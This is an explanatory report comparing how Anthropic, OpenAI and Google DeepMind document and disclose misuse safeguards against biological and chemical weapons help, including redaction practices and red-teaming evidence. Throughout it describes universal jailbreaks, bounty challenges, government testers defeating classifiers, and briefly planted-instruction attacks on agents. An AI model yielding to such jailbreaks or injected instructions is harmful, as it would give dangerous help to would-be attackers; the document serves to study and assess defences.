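# Confidential safeguard reports and public summaries of frontier AI protections

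## What a safeguard report is and who reads each version

A safeguard report is a document in which an AI developer argues, with evidence, that its protections against misuse are good enough for a particular model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, write these reports mainly about biological and chemical weapons. The full text usually stays inside the company, and the public gets a version with passages removed or a shorter description.

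A typical case is ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI released in July 2025 that could browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The public half of the record is a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and protections. In the card, titled *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and was activating the matching safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's rules forbid release at that level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so by launching the product, OpenAI was in effect claiming that they did.

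The argument for that claim belongs in the Safeguards Report, an internal document that goes to a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promises the public "information about safeguards" for models at this level, but not the report itself.

### The protections and how they fail

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model to cause serious harm. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks or flags the harmful ones. Developers also monitor accounts, ban abusers, and vet customers who have a legitimate need for restricted material. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls for "defense in depth," meaning several layers of safeguards, each designed to catch attempts that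 got past the one before.

OpenAI sorts these measures by the claim they support. A robustness claim is that users cannot get the dangerous help at all. The weaker usage-monitoring claim is that some users may get help, but the company will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A trust-based access claim is that the people given access would not misuse what they get. A weak safeguard does not necessarily undermine the whole case if another claim covers the same route to harm, so a single test result is hard to interpret on its own.

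People who want to defeat the protections use jailbreaks, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as adversarial prompts designed to get around refusal training. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a domain. Developers worry about it more than an isolated lapse because a weapons project requires answers to many questions and one person can pass the method on to others. Anthropic believes the danger at its novice-level threshold comes from large numbers of users with access to unguarded models.

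Red-teaming means authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards, in order to measure and repair them. The results depend heavily on how much effort the attackers make. In one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave automated attackers a budget of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help on every one. Even a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt would get through a hundred independent attempts without a failure only about 37% of the time. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production, so those scores cover only one layer of protection. To interpret a robustness score, a reader needs to know how many attempts it covers and which layers were running.

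### What goes into the report

The two companies' definitions largely agree. Both start from a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and by what route. Anthropic asks its staff for "a compelling case" that they have mapped the threats sufficiently, while OpenAI wants each route to harm matched with the safeguards that address it. Errors in the threat model affect everything that follows, because nobody tests protections against a route it omits.

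The report then lists the protections. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, this list must cover models that run on a partner's platform, where the safeguards may differ. It must also cover trusted users who get a version with reduced safeguards. For these users, the company must show that vetting, access controls and logging give equivalent assurance.

Then there is the test evidence. Anthropic requires red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools. OpenAI gives examples of what it might measure:

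- how often red-teamers succeed for a given amount of resources
- a monitor's recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct)
- the time the company takes to patch a newly known jailbreak
- how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices

None of these figures establishes whether the protections are sufficient. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to set the hours of red-teaming, the level of access or a pass mark, saying that a principled threshold depends on other factors, such as how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. OpenAI plans to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its Safety Advisory Group must then judge the overall residual risk, and may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. Neither policy attaches a number to "highly unlikely" or "sufficiently minimized",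 so the case for sufficiency rests largely on the written argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a public statement of September 2026 about cyber misuse, gives its conclusion in one sentence, in which the company said it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The reasoning behind such a conclusion takes much longer to set out, but readers need it to be able to dispute the conclusion.

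Other industries call a structured, evidence-based argument about risk a safety case. Anthropic has said that safety-case methods inspired the assessment process it adopted in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which deals with training runs rather than misuse, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

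The last part of Anthropic's report is a monitoring plan. Under the 2025 policy, staff had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk range, and to show that they would find and fix jailbreaks promptly. The company's leaders also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. OpenAI's list of contents has no separate heading for a monitoring plan, but it does have one for "notable limitations" in the information provided, which an outside reader would arguably turn to first.

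Safeguard reports cover more than misuse. Anthropic's also covered the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and OpenAI requires a separate kind of report about models that act against their operators' intentions. Not every new model gets a new report. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards and the testing behind them, so a new system card may rely on an argument written for an earlier product.

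### Redaction, summary and silence

Suppose a full report contained this invented sentence: "Outside testers spent 600 hours on the classifiers and found two universal jailbreaks, one of which still worked at launch."

A redacted version would keep the sentence but black out, for example, the hours and everything after "found". Readers would lose those facts but could see that the company had chosen to withhold them and where they belonged in the argument. A public summary might instead say "Outside testers examined our classifiers extensively," which is true but doesn't show that a jailbreak was left out. If the company publishes nothing, readers may not know that anyone wrote a report.

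Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules on disclosing redactions. Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has committed the company to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of its Risk Report, the periodic company-wide assessment that now contains its account of misuse safeguards. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, though it warns that many of the reasons will be "very high-level". It may redact for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, and the list is open-ended. Under the 2025 policy, the company had to publish only summaries of its safeguard reports. OpenAI allows its disclosures to be "redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property or safety, and sets no rule about marking what it leaves out.

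A redaction, even a clearly marked one, is material if it hides something a reader would need to judge the report's conclusion. Hiding the number of working jailbreaks may make the conclusion impossible to assess, but hiding a contractor's name does not. Anthropic applies a similar test to whole reports. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The company's own executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets that test, although employees who have the full text can object. A frank summary can be more informative than a heavily redacted report, but it doesn't show where material was left out, so readers can't tell what to ask for.

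A developer can withhold information from the public and still disclose it to others. In 2025, Anthropic expected that if it did not deploy a model publicly, it would probably share the evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing a summary.

### Who reads what

Anthropic's current rules concern Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. OpenAI still uses its 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to these policies, the companies' readers get the following.

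| Reader | Anthropic: Risk Report | OpenAI: Safeguards Report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Minimally redacted version for all regular-clearance staff; full text for at least 200 employees | On request, a summary of test results and recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information |
| Internal safety committee or officer | Full report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision | Full report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to leadership |
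| Board or trust | Full report, internal feedback and the decision, after executive approval | Board committee sees the process, can review decisions and can require reports; the board itself can reverse a decision |
| Government institute | No fixed right to the report | No fixed right to the report; access to models under testing agreements |
| Outside reviewer | When a review takes place, the full text apart from redactions the law requires or the company needs to keep its legal rights | Models to test, with and without safeguards; in some cases the company's methods |
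| Public | Redacted version, with each redaction disclosed | Information about safeguards, redacted or summarized where OpenAI considers it necessary |

The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to its policy. Neither the trust nor the board normally has to approve a Risk Report, but their approval is required when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already create. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation.

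Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave all regular-clearance staff access to the fully unredacted Risk Report. The company then cut the guaranteed readership to 200 people, explaining that some information material to its risk assessment is sensitive enough to need tighter access limits as the company grows.

The row for outside reviewers needs the most care. Anthropic commits to commissioning a review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted chapter on biological misuse would not trigger that duty by itself, though the trust can request a review of any report or section. OpenAI mostly offers a different service. According to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, organisations working on cybersecurity and biosecurity tested its models both with and without safety mitigations.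 Such testers can find out whether they can break a protection, but they cannot judge whether the company's written case for it is sound unless they also see that case.

Government institutes have been in much the same position. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated the capabilities of its o1-preview and o1 models. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger protections than its baseline, which is much less than handing over the report.

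### Where the arrangement came from

The idea that the public should get less information than governments predates safeguard reports. In May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted voluntary commitments. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to being transparent with the public about how they assess and manage severe risks, except insofar as publication would raise risks or reveal sensitive business information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

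The words "insofar as" in the exception excuse a company only from publishing the harmful part, and the rest of the duty still applies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* read the exception more broadly, to mean that companies need not provide any information where it applies. The text doesn't specify who should weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit, so in practice the company does. The phrase "as appropriate" also gives a signatory some discretion over how much its government receives.

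The commitments called for published safety frameworks but did not mention safeguard reports. Anthropic introduced those in October 2024, along with companion reports on its models' capabilities. It expected that gathering all the evidence in one place would give decision-makers a fuller picture and make it easier to ask others for feedback. OpenAI adopted both kinds of report in April 2025 and noted the parallel with Anthropic's policy in its framework. Safeguard reports therefore began as a tool for internal decisions, and the question of who else should read them came later.

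There are three main views on who should read a full safeguard report. The first is that it should stay confidential, with a summary for the public. The second is that developers should publish it and redact only specific details that would be dangerous. The third is that trusted reviewers outside the company should read the full text and tell the public whether its argument holds. The disagreement is mostly about a few matters of fact: how much the details of a safeguard help someone trying to defeat it, how much a reader can work out from a summary alone, and whether developers who choose their own redactions remove only what is dangerous. The case for outside review also depends on whether reviewers can stay independent of a company that decides what they see.

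## Anthropic's redacted safeguards report of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and published a redacted version of the model's safeguard report. The 25-page *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the company's tier of protection for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. A companion paper, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that the company activated the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the possibility.

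### The standard and the assumed attacker

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic declined to quantify this standard because nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in their way. It counted only the harm AI would add beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023.

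Anthropic also considered and rejected two stricter readings, one covering every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring safeguards that never fail. The company pointed out that its policy calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be odd if it expected perfect defences. That argument rules out a standard of perfection, but a reader could still reasonably think "robust" requires more than "significant obstacles". Anthropic was interpreting its own rule, though publishing the interpretation at least allowed others to dispute it.

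The threat model assumes that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic had consulted the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Because it expected an attack to take this long, Anthropic concentrated on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which leave the answers nearly as accurate and detailed as those of an unguarded model. Anthropic stated in its launch announcement that the new measures did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

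The main analysis leaves out an obvious case, an attacker who gets a good plan in one sitting and then carries it out offline. Anthropic had no confident view of how likely this was and excluded it provisionally, arguing that a person with months to spend would benefit far more from repeated advice. That may well be right, but a short exchange could still be enough. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review of the company's August 2026 assessment, raises this objection to the same assumption, arguing that an attacker may be stuck at only one or a few points and that a single interaction could get them past one.

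### The protections

The main new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers that checked both prompts and answers. Anthropic said its staff built them by sorting uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generating artificial examples of each, and training language models to block the prohibited ones. These classifiers supplemented ordinary refusal training. Slower classifiers would check conversations for jailbreaks afterwards. Outside vendors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Some customers could get an exemption from the classifiers after manual vetting.

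Anthropic also paid between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who reported universal jailbreaks. If a good one takes a skilled tester 50 hours, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. The amount matters because much of the later argument depends on friendly testers finding and reporting a jailbreak before an attacker can use it. Anthropic recognised that the programme could fail if a jailbreak sold for more elsewhere, and planned to track black-market prices.

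Anthropic expected to adjust the classifiers within about 1 to 10 days of learning about a jailbreak in many cases. If an attack exposed a more basic weakness, the fix could take weeks or months.

### What the tests measured

The best-known figures come from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier set of classifiers. Graders checked the answers against lists of expected details. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers worked for more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions.

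Four of the 339 testers succeeded, about 1.2%, but the percentage matters less than that anyone succeeded, because such methods can spread. The time they needed is more informative. Even after solving seven questions, they took at least three more hours to solve the last one, which suggests that their methods did not carry over easily. They also got feedback that a real attacker would not get, because graders told them whether their answers were good enough. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

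Anthropic argued that successful jailbreaks also tend to make the model less useful. It compared the testers' passing answers with those of a model without safeguards, whose scores it called "consistently much higher". Its table supports that for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4. Across all eight, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% of the unguarded model's total. Some of that gap reflects the rules of the challenge because, as Anthropic noted, testers moved on once they had a passing score and had no reason to look for more detail.

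A small trial gave more direct evidence. Anthropic split 24 novices with science or engineering backgrounds, but no biology experience, into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did not do statistically significantly better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also interrupted the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model as much.

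None of these results transfers directly to the product Anthropic released. The classifiers in the public challenge were earlier versions, and the deployed ones were smaller. Anthropic also aimed for fewer false alarms in the deployed system, which generally makes it harder to catch everything dangerous. The company conceded that the challenge results might overstate the deployed system's robustness. The challenge also used chemical-weapons questions, whereas the deployed classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's companion paper.

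To connect the old evidence to the new system, Anthropic ran its release candidate, the version it was preparing to launch, through several automated tests:

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks collected from outside testers of an early version | 98.3% (predecessor: 93.1%) |
| About 10,000 variations on 25 harmful biology questions, using known jailbreak techniques | 99.7% |
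| Queries from an internal trial of attack planning | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist virology questions | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two lowest figures look worse than they are because the question sets behind them leave out the most hazardous material. A classifier aimed at a narrow group of weapons should let many of those questions through.

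The comparison with the predecessor is the closest the report comes to connecting the old tests with the new product. The share of attacks that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%, roughly a fourfold improvement. But the testers had designed those attacks for an early version, and someone attacking the new system would look for weaknesses specific to it. The predecessor was also apparently the system from the 405-tester study, since Anthropic described it as having survived thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak. If so, the comparison doesn't involve the classifiers that four people beat. The public version contains only a few general sentences about human attacks on the release candidate itself. According to these, testers found several methods that worked, most of which gave badly degraded answers, and Anthropic had fixes for the weaknesses.

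The evidence on repairs is stronger. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided them by date, and trained a classifier on machine-generated variations of the older half. The share of newer prompts that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, although putting it into production could take days. However, the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

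The figures of 33 and 50 hours are now dated, because the hours a person needs are no longer a good measure of how hard it is to find a jailbreak. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry on all eight test questions against three generations of its biological classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. The comparison is inexact, since machine time is not equivalent to skilled human time and the classifiers had also changed.

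### The verdict on each route to misuse

Anthropic then examined seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. In judging them, it assumed that the attacker needs weeks of guidance and wants one of the weapons the classifiers cover.

| Route | Anthropic's verdict | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | The most likely route, with the risk greatly reduced | Such jailbreaks are hard to find and quick to fix |
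| A universal jailbreak the attacker discovers alone | Unlikely | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking |
| A secret jailbreak from someone else, such as a black-market seller | Unlikely | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
| A trusted customer's exemption | Unlikely overall | Vetting, monitoring and searches for leaked credentials |
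| Theft of the model for private use | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | Security controls |
| A stolen model that someone else makes widely available | Unlikely | Theft is hard, and Anthropic expects to notice and act |
| Seemingly harmless questions that add up to real help | Unlikely | The classifiers are designed to block this |

These reasons vary in quality. The argument about secret jailbreaks at least lists the events that would all have to happen. The argument about harmless questions mostly restates what the classifiers are for, and the public version reports no test aimed at that tactic. The argument about theft covers only "the vast majority of attackers", which leaves out some of the most capable ones. Anthropic had amended its policy that month so that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to cover sophisticated insiders.

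Anthropic gave a numerical forecast only for jailbreaks that anyone can find online. It expected a highly effective one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

The 10 to 20% forecast is for how much of the time a working method would be in public circulation, not how often attackers would succeed. That share depends on how many methods appear and how long each survives. If each lasted five days, about 7 to 15 a year would fit the forecast. Over a ten-week project, an attacker would then have a working method on 7 to 14 days on average. The gaps might not much hinder an attacker who could save questions for those days, but they would be a serious obstacle to one who needed answers as problems came up. Anthropic did not forecast how the days would be spread out. It expected the jailbreaks to yield somewhat worse answers, and it promised to consider costly countermeasures if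 jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected, without saying how much more.

Nine months later, in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months or more. As far as it could tell, the forecast had held comfortably. Its vendors had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces either, though the company admitted that they might not have got into the right ones. Anthropic had also expected to make repairs quickly, but jailbreaks it learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not publish the times.

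### What Anthropic withheld

On the report's second page, Anthropic gave three reasons for keeping the full version internal: it contained proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. The third reason could cover almost any unfinished work, including an analysis that pointed to a weakness, even if publishing it would not help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

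An appendix compares the evidence with each requirement of the policy and identifies two omissions. The report left out details of the threat models, which were "internal only", because Anthropic wanted to avoid making attempted misuse more likely, according to the companion paper. Anthropic had also documented how the safeguards worked on partners' platforms, but did not share the account "for confidentiality reasons". The companion paper provides some of this information. It describes the classifiers and access controls as consistent across platforms, and mentions "some technical implementation differences" in offline monitoring and rapid response without explaining them.

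Apart from those two entries, nothing in the text shows where Anthropic removed material. The public version doesn't give the number of jailbreaks found in the release candidate, the hours testers spent on it, the share of jailbreaks that offline monitoring caught, or the number of users with exemptions. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic redacted those figures or never had them.

### Which claims a reader can check

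Outsiders can test some of the claims about the finished product. Anyone can check whether a public jailbreak still works, though judging the answers takes a specialist. Independent red-teamers can record how long an attack takes them. Researchers can try the repair method on their own collections of attacks, because Anthropic relied on a published technique. Readers can also compare the company's interpretation of its standard with the policy, or notice that one row of a table doesn't fit the sentence describing it. Results from product tests soon go out of date because Anthropic keeps changing the classifiers.

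The results of outside testing also depend on what the testers know. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found universal jailbreaks using methods tailored to the company's defences. A week of failed attempts by a member of the public tells us much less about how a well-informed attacker would do.

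Other claims are clear enough to check, but only with access to Anthropic's records. One is the 98.3% figure, which depends on an unpublished collection of attacks. Others concern how long real repairs took, how well customers were vetted, how well offline monitoring performed, and whether the classifiers were running everywhere they should have been. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that they were not, a gap that no test of the public product would have revealed.

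The hardest claims to assess are those that depend on the hidden threat model. Anthropic believed that its assumptions were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk". Biologists can debate in general terms whether a novice needs weeks of help, but without knowing which weapons and steps Anthropic had in mind, they cannot say whether it chose the right ones or whether the classifiers match them. The perfect score on the internal trial means little to outsiders who don't know what the queries covered. The report's main conclusion, that Anthropic had put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, is also hard to assess, because the public can examine many of the obstacles but not the list of paths.

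Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold that list. But its policy required a "compelling case" on this point, and the public version makes that case mainly by naming the experts the company consulted.

### From Safeguards Reports to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved this material into its Risk Reports. In 2025 the company had argued that its safeguards met a standard, whereas in the February edition it rated the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons across all its models as "very low but not negligible". The misuse section adds operating details missing from the earlier report, including that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and that the bug bounty had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic also disclosed that it had given less priority to offline monitoring,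 one of its backstops in 2025, because the results were not "actionable enough". It marked its redactions, so readers can see that it removed an entire threat variant from the list. The section has no new equivalent of the 2025 test results, and Anthropic referred readers to the May 2025 report for its pre-release evidence, while noting that the classifiers had "evolved significantly" since then.

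The August edition is longer, at 186 pages, and discloses more about failures, with accounts of misuse-related incidents. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had revised its February verdict from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the security blog rud.is, Anthropic also considered whether attackers could hijack an exempted AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads, and judged it extremely unlikely that this would give them meaningful help with a biological weapon. Thezvi recounted that the company now offered rough probabilities for novel weapons, with a 1-in-50 chance of a catastrophe per decade towards the high end. In 2025 it had considered confident figures of this kind infeasible. Thezvi also found that the discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of ten controls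 that protect the model weights, and rud.is noted that the public version does not identify which six.

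## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed about misuse safeguards in 2025

In July and August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each released a model that they considered capable enough in biology to need extra protections. All three published some information about those protections, but only OpenAI presented its account as a summary of a named internal report. Google DeepMind referred to an internal safety case without publishing it, and xAI described no equivalent document.

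### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI introduced Safeguards Reports in April 2025 and promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The framework itself requires OpenAI to tell the public what it tested, why it decided to deploy, and any other factors that were decisive. After receiving a Safeguards Report, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose changes. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to.

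IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI model to receive the "High" biological classification. OpenAI announced the classification when it launched the model on 17 July 2025. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated the same day, OpenAI called the safeguards section a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report" and said the internal version contained details unsuitable for publication, such as information attackers could use.

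The summary covers the threat model in some depth. OpenAI considered two routes to harm, one in which the model helps novices make known biological threats and one in which it helps experts do so. The second goes beyond the company's formal threshold. With outside specialists, OpenAI mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and it marked some steps as critical. A critical step had to meet three tests:

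- failing at it would stop the attacker or cause a long delay
- several kinds of attacker would need to complete it
- AI would play a central part in completing it

OpenAI published these criteria but not the list of steps, so outside biologists can debate the method but not how well the company applied it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months.

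The company then sorted biological content into three categories. It trained the model to refuse all help with weaponization and to withhold detailed help with high-risk work that has legitimate uses, although vetted customers could eventually get that help. It classed general scientific explanations as low risk.

Two automated layers backed up this training. A fast classifier first flagged text about biology. A slower reasoning model then categorized the flagged text and assessed whether the user could safely see it. These checks covered all of the product's traffic, including the agent's calls to outside tools. OpenAI also banned abusive accounts, ran a bug bounty and had a team to patch new jailbreaks.

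OpenAI published test results for each automated layer:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Trained model | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Biology classifier | Text resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of alarms correct |
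| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Caught 83.8% of harmful content; 64.7% of alarms correct |

The reasoning monitor missed about one in six harmful items, but OpenAI chose hard cases for that test, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. The figures can't be multiplied to find the share of attacks that would get past every layer, because each test used different material and a trick that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. OpenAI's claim that users could not cause severe harm depends on that combined share, which the card does not report.

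Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs attacked the combined layers and submitted 179 sets of conversations, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Sixteen of the 179 sets exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't publish the threshold or the hours the testers had spent. It also didn't publish how many of the 16 it patched, so it is unclear how many were real failures.

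In another test, people without a background in biosafety took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents. They used ordinary search tools for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent as well for the other. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, which it had defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the benefit exceeded that threshold, so the trial was not designed to rule out a smaller benefit. Judging by the published averages and margins of error, the gain on the abrin quiz was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to a little over 0.6.

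Later in the card, OpenAI gave a low rating to the risk that someone could combine individually harmless answers across many sessions. It cited this trial, in which novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift". The trial was a one-hour quiz, so it is poor evidence about a tactic that could take weeks.

FAR.AI, an outside AI safety research organisation, also found weaknesses. In 40 hours of testing, it found three ways past some of the product's defences, but none past all of them. It warned that relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure, but judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than others it had tested in a comparable way.

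The UK AI Security Institute saw non-public material, including the text of OpenAI's content policy and the reasoning of its monitor models. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and acknowledged that the extra information had made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. US government testers also had early access, but the system card contains no separate findings from them.

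### What changed for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the same statement about an internal Safeguards Report and refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for the full threat model. OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent, did not retest them as separate components, and reprinted the old results.

OpenAI's framework allows that kind of reuse, but the company was for the first time offering a model at this risk level through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI might not know whether a suspicious request came from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. It introduced an identifier that developers could use to tell their users apart, and said it might cut off developers who refused to adopt it after repeated harmful requests.

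The new evidence came mainly from red-teaming. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered three of them practically useful for weapons development and said its monitor would have blocked all three. On a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI checked 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and attributed the other two to errors in its grading rubrics.

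The 277 reports came down to six distinct jailbreak types, each of which could be used repeatedly, so a success rate of 1% per attempt understates the risk. The retrospective checks are also limited, because an attacker who ran into the monitor would try to get past it too.

The British institute again had non-public information, this time including the design of the monitoring system. One of its jailbreaks got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the card came out. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on catching users in time. The jailbreak weakens the case for the card's stronger claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in the threat model.

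FAR.AI spent another 80 hours testing GPT-5. It found a possible route past the monitoring system, though the answers it got that way were much worse. OpenAI said that it was fixing some of FAR.AI's findings and that its section on residual risk outlined any it had not addressed. That section covers four general areas, such as unclear policy boundaries and the difficulty of supervising API customers. It doesn't connect any of them to a particular finding, so readers can't tell which weaknesses were still open at launch.

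### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Two versions of the framework applied during 2025, one from February and one from September. ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, describes a process that ends with a safety case, which a corporate governance body must approve before the model becomes generally available.

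A dispute in spring 2025 centred on the gap between the public's first access to a model and its general availability, which can come well after. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson had said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, at least two weeks after the model's release. In it, Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available.

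Safeguard information is most useful if it appears by the first day of public access, even for a preview. Google could argue that a preview isn't a full release, but one that the public can use carries much the same misuse risk. OpenAI also published late earlier in the year, taking weeks to release a system card for its Deep Research model, according to Fortune.

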